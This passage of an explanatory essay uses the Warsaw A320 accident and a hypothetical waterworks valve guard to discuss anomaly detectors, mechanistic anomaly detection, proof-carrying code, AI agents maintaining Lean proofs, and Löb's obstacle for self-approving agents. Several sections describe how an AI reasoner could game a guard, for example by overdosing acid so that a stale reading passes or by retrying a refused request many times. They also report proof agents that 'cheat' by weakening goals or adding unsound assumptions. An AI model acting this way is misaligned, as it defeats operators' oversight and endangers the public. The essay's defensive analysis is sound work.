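- Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels. They extended only if both main landing gears carried enough load to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both turned faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
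- Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forwards. They deployed only if the load compressed both shock absorbers.
- The wheel brakes worked only once the wheels on both sides had reached 80% of a reference speed, which a computer calculated.

The conditions for the spoilers and reversers were a proxy for "the aircraft is on the ground". Engineers had good reason to require that the aircraft be on the ground. In 1991, a thrust reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed in flight and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board, according to *Boeing 767-300ER* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

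At Warsaw, an earlier flight had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, on the approach. The pilots followed their airline's advice and added about 20 knots to the normal approach speed of 130. The control tower reported a light wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front was crossing the airport and the wind had shifted behind the aircraft. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot landed with the aircraft banked to the right to counter the crosswind.

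| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main gear touches down at 170 knots over the ground | 770 m |
| 3 | Nose gear touches down | 1,030 m |
| 4 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust, without effect | 1,110 m |
| 9 | Left main gear registers contact | 1,530 m |
| 11 | Spoilers reach full extension | 1,680 m |
| 14 | Reversers reach full power | 1,900 m |
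| 31 | Aircraft runs off the end at 72 knots | 2,800 m |
| 34 | Aircraft hits an embankment | 2,890 m |

The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. By then the aircraft had too little runway left to stop, and the crew had no way to override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers. The crash killed the training captain in the right-hand seat and broke open the fuel tanks. Of the 64 passengers, 63 escaped from the burning aircraft, and one died in the smoke. Another 51 people were seriously injured.

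### Why the computers did not register the landing

The load on the wheels was too low to compress both main shock absorbers, which takes at least 12.6 tonnes. Leyman, an engineer with previous connections to Airbus, estimates in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that when the nose wheel came down, the wheels were carrying 9.3 tonnes and the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. Even a landing with the wings level would have delayed the brakes by about four seconds.

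The wheels were also turning too slowly. About 3 mm of water covered the runway and several tyres were worn, so the tyres slid on the water. The two accounts differ on whether the logic required a wheel speed of 72 knots at both main gears or only at one, but according to Leyman, even the wheels on the runway never reached that speed.

The designers had joined the two spoiler conditions with "or", so that either signal would be enough if the other failed. But the aircraft's high speed contributed to both failures, because it kept the load low, and the low load made the tyres more likely to slide.

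The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the main cause and the design of the braking systems as a contributing cause. Leyman calculates that the aircraft could have stopped on the runway if the logic had responded to one main wheel and the nose wheel, as it does on the larger A330 and A340. It could also have stopped if the crew had kept within the airline's speed and tailwind limits, or if the tyres had gripped. Leyman sees no point in singling out one cause.

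Nothing in the official report suggests that the software broke its specification. If someone had proved that the reversers never deploy unless both shock absorbers are compressed, the theorem would have held throughout the landing. It would protect against deploying a reverser in the air, but not against the program failing to detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

The designers would have had to prove that the brakes respond soon after the aircraft lands to cover the second case. The code has no variable for whether the aircraft has landed, so the proof would need a model of the landing gear. If that model assumed that wheels always spin up on contact with the runway, the proof would have succeeded and the aircraft would still have slid past 1,500 metres.

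### Later changes to the condition

In 1994 the US regulator, the FAA, ordered airlines to fit two-stage shock absorbers to the A320 so that the aircraft would detect the ground sooner. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994) does not mention the Warsaw accident and cites an Airbus bulletin from three months before it, so engineers may already have known of the problem. One commenter objected that the new part only made passengers more comfortable. The FAA replied that the existing design could delay braking and was unsafe.

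The French regulator DGAC's order *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) required airlines to switch on a new function for landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. According to Airbus' *Safety First* (2010), the function partly extends the spoilers when only one main gear is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust.

By 2010 Airbus was also dealing with the opposite mistake. If a pilot was late in reducing engine power, the aircraft could bounce. If the pilot then reduced power within three seconds of the first touchdown, the spoilers extended while the aircraft was back in the air, and it dropped 5 to 15 feet. Airbus found that spoilers extending during a bounce were the root cause of 15 to 20% of hard landings.

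### Detectors that learn what is normal

The A320's designers chose their signals by hand. A program can instead learn from past data what normal operation looks like and treat anything sufficiently different as abnormal. At the waterworks, flow and pressure usually rise together when the pumps work harder. A burst main makes the flow rise and the pressure fall, possibly with both still inside their approved ranges. N₅ checks the two ranges separately, so it would miss such a burst, but a detector trained on two years of readings could give it a high anomaly score.

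The operators then need a threshold for the score. They can set one using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques with a guarantee that holds however the detector computes its scores.

1. Collect the scores from 999 moments when the plant was operating normally, none of which the detector saw in training.
2. Find the tenth-highest score.
3. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is higher than that.

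Suppose the new moment is also normal and exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score triggers a false alarm only if it is among the top ten of the 1,000, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This bound holds even if the detector is a neural network that nobody understands.

This guarantee doesn't cover how many dangers the detector catches. A detector that scored every moment with a random number would have the same guarantee, and would miss 99% of burst mains. To estimate how many dangers a detector misses, the operators need examples of dangers that resemble future ones. The 1% false alarm rate is also an average over all normal moments, so the false alarms could all come during thunderstorms.

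Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it fails if the operators collect their 999 scores in summer and use the threshold during the spring thaw. The engineers who certified the Boeing 767 faced a similar problem. Before the Lauda Air crash, airlines had reported more than 100 cases of reversers deploying in flight, on several models, without serious control problems. But the 767's engines sat further forward than those of earlier designs, so at high speed and power the reversed air flowed over the wing and destroyed its lift. The flight tests had used low speeds and idling engines. The earlier cases and these tests were therefore poor evidence about a reversal at high speed and power.

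Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of a learned world model's error often assume that the data come from a fixed source. A system that learns can break this assumption by changing its own behaviour. In his example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has hardly any data from there and none on the forklifts that use it.

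Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot gathers data, and having the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. This is an untested research agenda, but a guard could apply the same idea by refusing requests in states unlike any in its records. Like N₄, it would then have the weakness of refusing requests in emergencies.

### Why most alarms are false

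Even a detector that meets its stated accuracy can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 at the waterworks happens under abnormal conditions. The detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. Over a million decisions, we would expect the following.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
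| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. At one decision a minute, a million decisions take just under two years. The duty engineer would get about 15 alarms a day, and roughly one a week would be real. An engineer who has looked into a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one without checking.

The detector is still useful because an alarm raises the probability of abnormal conditions from 0.01% to 1%, and silence lowers it to about one in a million. If opening the valve in abnormal conditions always does harm, the risk after an alarm is the 1% used in the earlier calculation, so the guard should keep the valve closed on an ordinary night but open it during the fire.

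For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. To guarantee that rate, the conformal method would need at least 9,999 normal scores, all exchangeable with the new score.

Adding a second detector with the same error rates may be a simpler solution, but it relies on the two detectors making independent mistakes. If they do, about half the cases in which both raise an alarm are real. But one cause can easily make two measurements fail together, as happened with the strut and wheel signals at Warsaw. A power surge that disturbed every sensor at the plant could set off both detectors at once.

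### Looking for the usual reason

Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have proposed looking at why a model gives its answer. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts very accurately what the cameras will record. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell them apart by checking the prediction alone.

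The proposal is to find the explanation for the model's predictions on cases without tampering, then test whether that explanation also accounts for its prediction in a new case. If it does, the case counts as normal. If the model reaches the same prediction in some other way, the detector flags the case.

At the waterworks, a model might usually predict that the chlorine sensor will read 3.0 because the water in the tank will be at 3.0. One day it might make the same prediction because a worker has taken the sensor out of the tank and left it in a bucket of water with the same chlorine level. A detector that examined only the readings would find nothing unusual. But if the model had learned about the bucket from a maintenance email, its internal calculation would differ from the usual one. A detector that examined the calculation could flag this difference even if nobody had listed buckets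 as a danger or understood the whole calculation.

The method can help only if the model's data differ between safe and unsafe conditions. If the data are the same whether or not a worker is in the pipe, the model predicts no trouble for its usual reason in both cases. The reason can also be unusual when nothing is wrong, such as when the model first takes a new pump into account.

It is also hard to define "the same reason" precisely. ARC has tried to do so mathematically with heuristic arguments, which are explanations that fall short of proofs. In a LessWrong post written mostly by Erik, a researcher working with several others, the preferred approach is to build detectors and test them on increasingly hard problems without waiting for a definition.

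In 2023, the research group EleutherAI created test cases of this kind by training language models to answer accurately when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". A detector passes the test if it can identify from the model's internal activity when the model has switched to Bob's method, without having been trained on labelled examples of it.

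*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested many detectors on such models. Some separated the two kinds of behaviour well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them. The paper concludes that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs further advances for high-stakes ones. On that evidence, operators in 2026 could use such a detector to choose cases for an engineer to review, but shouldn't let it decide when to open the valve.

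### When the reasoner can change the condition

Unlike a storm, a general reasoner can time its actions according to what the guard measures. Its actions can also make the exception condition true or make it appear true.

In *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, the 2011 online discussion where someone suggested isolating an AI that writes proofs, a participant recalls an Isaac Asimov story about robots that cannot kill people but can let them come to harm. Such a robot could put someone in deadly danger, which its rule permits because the robot can rescue the person, and then decide not to rescue them. Another participant identifies the story as "Little Lost Robot" and points out that a character only speculates about this and it never happens.

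The rule fails because it checks each action separately. When the robot creates the danger, the person can still be saved, so the action passes. When the robot later does nothing, there is no action to check. The safety shields described earlier avoid this mistake because they treat doing nothing as an action and block it when it would remove the last chance of rescue. A danger that only the reasoner can avert should count as a danger from the start, since nobody can prove that the reasoner will avert it.

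The same kind of trick would work on the waterworks. Suppose the reasoner can also add acid to adjust the water's pH, and N₅ accepts readings up to five minutes old. The reasoner adds far too much acid and requests "open" a minute later. The last pH reading is then four minutes old and within its range, so the guard opens the valve, and the proof is still valid. A reasoner could do this by accident, because it had learned that requests succeed more often soon after a good reading.

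The designers can fix this by requiring a reading taken after the most recent dose, once the water has had time to mix. Requiring a proof that no request can ever turn N₅ from false to true would rule out useful work, because the operators want the reasoner to correct the pH of bad water and then open the valve.

A narrower, more practical rule lets the reasoner bring the plant into its ordinary approved range but prevents it from triggering the clauses that relax the limits. If low pressure in the mains counted as an emergency and allowed the valve to open on weaker evidence, the reasoner could create the emergency by turning off a pump. In N₅ only the duty engineer can declare a fire, so the reasoner would have to persuade the engineer to declare one.

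Statistical guarantees also weaken when the reasoner chooses which cases the detector sees. Suppose a detector misses 1% of abnormal cases and the reasoner tries 100 versions of the same harmful request. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guard can limit this risk by locking the valve after a few refusals until an engineer reviews them.

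One participant in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* gives a more extreme example. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but which may make only 10,000 a day, could spin the Earth so fast that a day lasted a fraction of a second. A waterworks doesn't need to plan for that, but a controller that could reset the plant's clock could similarly make an old reading look new. The reasoner should therefore be unable to change the clock.

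### Who should judge the condition

The operators could leave the judgement to a fixed monitor, a person or the reasoner.

A fixed monitor is a program like the one that evaluates N₅. People can verify it, and no argument can change its result. But it applies the same test even in situations its designers never considered, as the A320's logic did for nine seconds on a flooded runway.

People can use information that no sensor records. The pilots at Warsaw tried to brake as soon as the right wheels touched, and they were closer to the truth than the computers about whether the plane had landed. But they wrongly thought that both main gears were firmly down, and they had not acted on the strong tailwind shown on their cockpit display. People also need time to respond, and Waymo's cars in San Francisco had to wait in a queue when they asked for human confirmation.

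The reasoner may be the best informed of the three. It can read an email about a weld inspection and work out that somebody will be in the pipe that afternoon, which N₅ would miss if nobody had opened a maintenance permit. But if the reasoner's judgment alone is enough to open the valve, the theorem guarantees only that the valve opens when the reasoner thinks it should. One suggestion in the 2011 discussion is to program an AI to ask people about any plan whose calculated value seems implausibly high. This would help with some errors, but the AI calculates the values, so it would still decide which plans people see.

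In ordinary operation, it is reasonable to let any judge block an opening but let none permit one alone. The valve would then open only if the reasoner requests it, N₅ is true, and no engineer has objected. It is easy to prove that adding a veto can never cause an additional opening. However, if each of the three judges independently blocks 1% of harmless requests, about 3% of those requests will be refused. Letting any one judge permit an opening would reduce wrongful refusals, but a single mistake could then send bad water into the pipes.

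### When refusing also does harm

Vetoes work well when refusing an action is harmless, but during a fire or on a runway, refusing may cause harm. If every available choice could cause serious harm, no one can prove that a guard will always prevent it, and people have to compare the possible harms, as they do when they choose the fallbacks for N₅.

They can also look for an action between the two extremes. For example, the spoilers that extend partway when one main gear is on the ground help an aircraft that has landed and do less harm than full spoilers if it has not. Airbus later also used partial extension against bounces. It describes simulations of about a dozen hard landings in which partial extension cut the average load at the second touchdown from 3.2 times the force of gravity to 1.7. At the waterworks, the guard could open the valve for the fire engines and send every household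 a fixed notice not to drink the water.

Another option is a manual override, which the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw recommended studying for emergency use of the spoilers and reversers. An override would have helped these pilots, but it would also have let a pilot deploy a reverser in the air by mistake. The American and French orders improved the automatic detection and response instead.

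It is often better to decide earlier, while a harmless option still exists. The commission found that the Warsaw crew could have abandoned the landing and flown another approach. Once the aircraft was sliding along the runway, each second without brakes increased the danger.

The waterworks operators can get a similar margin by keeping a reserve tank on the town's side of the valve. If the hydrants use 50 litres a second and an engineer needs an hour to reach the plant, a reserve of 180,000 litres lets the guard refuse during that hour without cutting off water to the fire engines. The designers could then prove that the control program never closes the valve for routine refilling unless the reserve tank's gauge reads full, though somebody would still have to check that the gauge was accurate.

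## Whether a system can check and reuse the proofs about itself

The reasoner at the waterworks can read the six-case proof of R. It is harder to say whether the reasoner would understand it, because "understand" could mean checking the proof, explaining what it assumes, relying on its conclusion when making plans, or adapting it after the code changes. A system can do one of these well and another badly, so each needs its own test.

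### Four tests on the waterworks proof

We can test whether the system can check proofs by giving it the six-case proof, which it should accept, and a bad proof for the faulty guard that checks the chlorine only on opening, which it should reject. The bad step is the inference that c is at most 4 after a dose because it was at most 4 before. An ordinary proof checker passes this test once somebody has written both proofs formally, even though it has no information about chlorine. A language model that only reads the proofs may miss the bad step, so the reasoner should run a checker instead of trusting its own reading.

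We can test whether a system can explain the theorem by describing events at the plant and asking which of them could still put over-chlorinated water into the pipes. A faulty sensor could, and so could a worker who pours in chlorine by hand. Replacing the reasoner could not, nor could chlorine that decays faster than usual. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, but the worker would not appear in this list, because "Only a dose raises c" is part of the model's definition of a step, not an axiom. The system therefore has to read the definitions and compare them with the plant.

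A full answer for real software is longer. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows. They assume, among other things, that the Rust compiler, the two programs that translate Rust code into Lean, Lean's kernel, and the models of processor instructions are correct. They note that the theorems prove the code gives the right results but don't rule out an attacker learning secrets from its timing. Microsoft generates web pages that show developers the conditions and remaining assumptions for each verified function, so ordinary software can provide much of this explanation.

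Relying on the proof means using its conclusion without going through the argument again. Suppose the reasoner plans to request "open" at 6 a.m. It doesn't need to work out whether this could send water above 4 mg/L into the town, because the guard would refuse the request in that case. It does need a plan for being refused, and it can't conclude that the water is fit to drink, since R covers only chlorine. The level stays within the limit while the valve is open because the guard checks doses. We can test whether the reasoner uses the proof correctly by suggesting, mistakenly, that this check is unnecessary because the level never exceeds 4 while the valve is open. By contrast, Ho and colleagues were right to remove some loops from SymCrypt after proving that a single pass was always enough.

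One can test whether a system adapts its proofs by changing the code and asking for a new proof. With the slower pump described earlier, the system has to find the stronger condition J, which also counts the chlorine still in the pipe. A second change should make R false, for example by removing "+ d" from the guard's check. The system should then report that the code is wrong and give a counterexample, and it fails the test if it instead changes R without saying so until it can complete a proof.

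### Proof-carrying code

Suppose the reasoner at the waterworks writes a new guard and asks the operators to install it. They can accept code from an author they don't trust if it comes with a proof they can check. The computer scientist George Necula described this method in his 1997 paper "Proof-Carrying Code". He and Peter Lee had already tried it on packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system to select network traffic.

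1. The operators publish a policy, which contains R, the model of the plant and the logical rules that a proof may use.
2. The reasoner writes the guard. If the code contains loops, the reasoner supplies an invariant for each one.
3. A program called a verification-condition generator turns the code and the policy into a formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. For the guard, one part of it is "if the valve is open, c is at most 4 and the guard passes dose d, then c + d is at most 4".
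4. The reasoner finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.
5. The operators' computer generates the formula again from the code it received, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
6. If the check succeeds, the computer installs the new guard. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Because the operators generate the formula themselves, the reasoner can't substitute a valid proof about some other program. If somebody alters the code in transit, either the check fails or the altered code also obeys the policy. The altered guard might still be useless, since a guard that refuses every request satisfies R. The policy should therefore also require the guard to pass "open" whenever the water is within the limit.

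The operators must trust the policy, the generator and the checker, but they don't need to trust the reasoner or any tool it used. This arrangement fails if the reasoner can edit the policy, the generator or the checker.

### Which parts of a proof survive a change

The proof of R refers to the reasoner only as the source of some request, so the operators can replace the reasoner without changing the proof, but other changes require more work.

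| Change | What must be proved again |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained reasoner | Nothing |
| A new chlorine sensor | Nothing, but somebody has to test the sensor |
| A rewritten check on doses | Case 3 (a dose with the valve open), and the part of case 6 that covers negative doses |
| A new request that mixes in water from a second tank | A new case for that request |
| A limit of 3 instead of 4, in both R and the guard | The same six cases, with 3 in place of 4 |
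| The slower pump | Every case, with J in place of R, and a new case for the pending dose |

The new case for the second tank shows how the old proof helps. Mixed water has a chlorine level between the levels of the two tanks. R already guarantees that the first tank's level is at most 4 when the valve is open, so the guard only needs to check the second tank's level.

Large programs need the same separation between their parts. Ho and colleagues give each function a theorem that states which inputs it accepts and what it returns. Proofs about other functions can then use the theorem instead of the code. One example function computes the remainder after division by 3,329, using multiplication and a shift instead of slow division. Its theorem states that for any input below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the correct remainder. If a programmer substituted a faster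 calculation and proved the same theorem for it, every proof that used the theorem would still be valid. If the new version worked only for inputs below 5,000, Lean would reject proofs about any function that might pass it 5,000 or more.

A theorem proved for one program can also be useful in another. ML-KEM, a standard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, fills a table with pseudo-random numbers and discards any that are too large. It isn't obvious that this process ever finishes. An AI agent took less than an hour to write a 1,400-line proof that it does, and Ho and colleagues extended the result to three functions in a signature algorithm.

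A proof assistant finds the steps that a change has broken by running the whole proof again and reporting the lines that fail. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, gives an example from pure mathematics. When a new paper improved a constant from 12 to 11, Tao's group changed the number in their main theorem, and about 90% of the thousands of lines still worked.

Whether a system can check and reuse the proofs about itself depends on the model changing along with the system. For SymCrypt, a program called Aeneas generates the Lean model from the current Rust code, so the model matches the code. But no program updates the model of the tank when a plumber moves the dosing pipe.

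### Proof checkers that people have verified

All of this relies on the proof checker. The checker is itself a program, so people can try to prove that it accepts only valid proofs. Running that proof through the same checker gives little reassurance, because a checker that accepted everything would accept it too. Two of the best-known projects therefore used a different program to check the final proof.

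Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a small, simple checker. This checker is slow to use because every proof must spell out tiny steps. Milawa therefore uses it to check a proof about a more capable checker, which allows bigger steps. The proof shows that the simple checker could accept any statement the more capable one accepts, given a longer proof. Milawa then switches to the more capable checker and repeats the process. These proofs show that the later checkers are sound if the first one is. Davis and Magnus Myreen later showed that the first one is sound, using a separate proof assistant called HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 2,000-line kernel follows the logic, and they connected this to an earlier proof about the machine code that runs it.

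Candle, published in 2022, is a verified copy of the proof assistant HOL Light. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic Candle implements. This proof protects against programming mistakes in Candle. But HOL4 uses essentially the same logic, so a contradiction in that logic would undermine both systems.

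Lean4Lean is a proof checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that it can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50% longer than the original checker, which is written in C++. Because Lean4Lean is a Lean program, people can prove theorems about it in Lean. When the paper was written, Carneiro had taken only the first steps towards proving it correct.

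| Checker | What its developers established | What must still be right |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | It prints only true statements when it runs on a verified Lisp system | HOL4, the processor model and the hardware |
| Candle | Every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic | HOL4, an assumption about sets that higher-order logic cannot prove, the processor model and the hardware |
| Lean4Lean, in 2024 | It can recheck a very large library, but its correctness proof was unfinished | Lean4Lean itself, and the compiler and hardware that run it |

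Even without a finished proof, Lean4Lean is useful as a second checker. Lean's developers run a website where anyone can submit another, so that disagreements between checkers expose bugs, though an error in the logic they all implement could still go undetected.

If the reasoner offered the operators a faster proof checker, they could use Milawa's method. They would ask for a proof that the new checker accepts only statements that can also be proved with the current one, and they would check that proof with the current checker.

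### AI agents that maintain proofs

Most software changes often, and each change can break thousands of lines of proof. As a result, verified software used to take a lot of work to maintain as well as to write. The strongest recent evidence that AI can do this work comes from SymCrypt and the programming language Move.

The SymCrypt project covers about 16,700 lines of Rust, with 237,000 lines of Lean. Developers rerun the proofs when the code changes. Microsoft says a broken proof means either that the proof needs updating or that the change has exposed a real mistake. It also says that agents repair proofs after programmers reorganise the code. Ho and colleagues also give the agents written instructions for repairing proofs when Aeneas itself changes.

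In one case an agent responded correctly to a failed proof. SymCrypt's code for the hash function SHA-3 can deliver its output over several calls. If a call began partway through an eight-byte block, the code overwrote bytes it had just written. The agent could not complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line correction. SymCrypt's engineers found the same bug independently by testing.

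Ho and colleagues say that the models still sometimes try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal. Agents writing proofs therefore need human approval to edit the specifications, axioms or Rust code, and people review the main theorem statements.

Verification has become much faster. One part of ML-KEM initially took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues do not calculate a speed-up from AI, because their other tools also improved. They estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average. At $3 a line, 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000, though costs vary widely between algorithms.

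Move is a language for writing blockchain contracts. Its borrow checker is meant to reject any program that could use a reference to data that no longer exists, a mistake an attacker might exploit to steal money. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new borrow checker and a proof in Lean that the programs it accepts cannot make this mistake. Ilya Sergey, a co-author, produced the 39,000 lines of Lean with Claude Code in 27 working days.

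In the blog post *Verifying Move Borrow Checker in Lean*, Sergey (2026) estimates that this would have taken him five to six months of full-time work without AI. The paper says that such a project would traditionally take a person-year. Both figures are expert guesses, because nobody repeated the project without AI. The 27 days also leave out some exploratory work, done between May 2024 and November 2025 according to Sergey's slides, *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker* (2026).

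The most relevant result for reuse came when Sergey extended the finished proof to cover vectors, which are lists of values. This required changes to more than 30 files, but the AI completed them in a day because most followed the same pattern. Adding enumerated types, whose values can take several different forms, took five days. The AI's proposed representations broke a property the proof needed, so Sergey had to design one that preserved it.

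The AI also did well at tasks like finding J. The main proof uses an invariant with 35 clauses, most of which the AI suggested. When a case failed, the AI proposed stronger conditions and Sergey decided which to keep. Failed proofs exposed three mistakes in the rules, including one in the borrow checker's design that made it reject some valid programs.

The AI's weaknesses were mostly in strategy. Nowacki and colleagues report that it sometimes kept trying to prove a false statement when the proof needed a different approach. Sergey estimates that human steering made up about 30% of the effort. He also spent about a week using the same AI on a less conventional proof and got no usable result. The Move proof probably benefited from following a standard method with many published examples.

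Nowacki and colleagues still had to make sure that the theorem applied to real programs. It has 23 preconditions, and if no program could meet them all, the theorem would be vacuously true. They wrote a test that evaluates every precondition for a particular run, and applied it to 31 programs. Each program passed and received a certificate that Lean's kernel can check.

In another project, Zoe Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code adapt a proof about one step of a compiler to a related step that differed in important ways. The original 4,200-line proof had taken human experts several months. Claude Code wrote the new proof, about 6,000 lines long, in 94.5 hours with human guidance, but no person wrote any of the proof code. Because the AI had the original as a template, the comparison does not measure how long it would have taken to devise the method without one.

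Faster repair makes a strict release rule practical. Amazon's Cedar, a language for access permissions, already has one. According to the slide deck *Lean*, no version of Cedar ships unless its model, proofs and tests are all up to date. The waterworks could apply the same rule to its guard.

### When the proof is about the AI's own guard

These projects provide good evidence that AI agents can adapt proofs, at least when the method is familiar and an expert is directing them. They provide much less evidence about whether agents can rely on proofs, because none of them tested whether an agent uses a theorem correctly when planning its own actions. The agents also worked on software other than their own (a cryptographic library, a borrow checker and a compiler), as did those in the AlphaProof Code and CompCert4Lean projects described earlier.

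A reasoner that maintains the proof about its own guard might behave differently, because a looser guard would let more of its requests through. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof, and the operators could prevent the reasoner from editing R. But some repairs also require changes to the model. After the pump is replaced, somebody has to add the pending dose p to the model and describe how it reaches the tank. If the reasoner wrote this part and assumed that a pending dose never exceeds 0.1, it could prove R for a guard that lets through far too much chlorine. The operators should therefore approve every change to the model, even if they leave the proof to the reasoner.

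Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving a model the same broken proof many times, sometimes saying that the guard restricts another system and sometimes that it restricts the model's own requests. They could then compare how often the model loosens an assumption. A difference between the two conditions would be a reason to have a separate system do the repairs. Even if there were no difference, the model might recognise the experiment as a test and behave differently when running a plant.

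## Self-reference and the limits of self-trust

To prove that Candle is sound, its developers had to assume something about sets that higher-order logic cannot prove. No better proof could have avoided such an assumption, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. His result limits what an AI system can prove about its own reasoning, and about a successor that reasons in the same way. It is still possible to prove that a new version of the waterworks guard obeys R.

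### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Proofs are strings of symbols, which we can encode as numbers, so a theory about numbers can also express statements about proofs, including its own. For a theory T, we write □P for the statement "T proves P".

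Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory T that includes enough arithmetic does not prove the statement "T does not prove 0 = 1".

One might still expect T to prove, for each statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can do this only for statements it proves anyway:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The derivation needs three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories.

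- (a) If T proves P, then T proves □P, because T can reproduce the steps of checking a proof.
- (b) T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because one can join a proof of P → Q to a proof of P.
- (c) T proves □P → □□P, because T can carry out the argument for (a) itself.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel found a general way to construct such sentences. For any P, his method gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P".

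Every line below is a theorem of T.

1. □P → P (the assumption)
2. L → (□L → P) (one half of what T proves about L)
3. □(L → (□L → P)) (from 2, by a)
4. □L → □(□L → P) (from 3, by b)
5. □L → (□□L → □P) (from 4, by b)
6. □L → □□L (by c)
7. □L → □P (from 5 and 6)
8. □L → P (from 7 and 1)
9. L (from 8, by the other half of what T proves about L)
10. □L (from 9, by a)
11. P (from 8 and 10) ∎

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P then amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, so only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.

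None of this is a reason to doubt Peano arithmetic. Standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and hardly any mathematicians doubt that it is. But the proof has to come from outside Peano arithmetic. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

### An agent that approves its successor

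Suppose the waterworks has a controller that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. This controller is considering handing over to a faster one, which also acts only on proofs in T. The old controller can't check the new one's actions one by one, because the new one will face conditions that nobody has listed and will find proofs that the old one would have missed. The old controller therefore needs a general argument that the new one's actions will be safe. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about this situation, in which an agent has to reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

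1. The new controller takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the new controller does is safe.

Line 2 is □P → P, where P is "this action is safe", and the old controller has to prove it for every action the new one might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that all those actions are safe, including a dose of 50 mg/L with the valve open. T also proves by simple arithmetic that this dose breaks the limit, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the old controller can't prove line 2 for every action and must reject the new one, even though both apply the same standard.

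Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve of successors with the same design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Much of the later work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

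### Four ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P. Construct T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A controller that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, because T₅ includes the axiom "if T₄ proves P, then P" for every P. After five replacements, however, the waterworks' controller uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor in this way.

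Herreshoff found an infinite series of theories, but an agent relying on it can put off a task forever. Suppose the operators ask for the mains to be flushed eventually. Today's controller proves that tomorrow's will ensure this, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's controller does the same, and the mains are never flushed. This can happen because "eventually" is a liveness property. R can't fail this way if every controller checks its own actions, because a breach of R would have to occur on some particular day.

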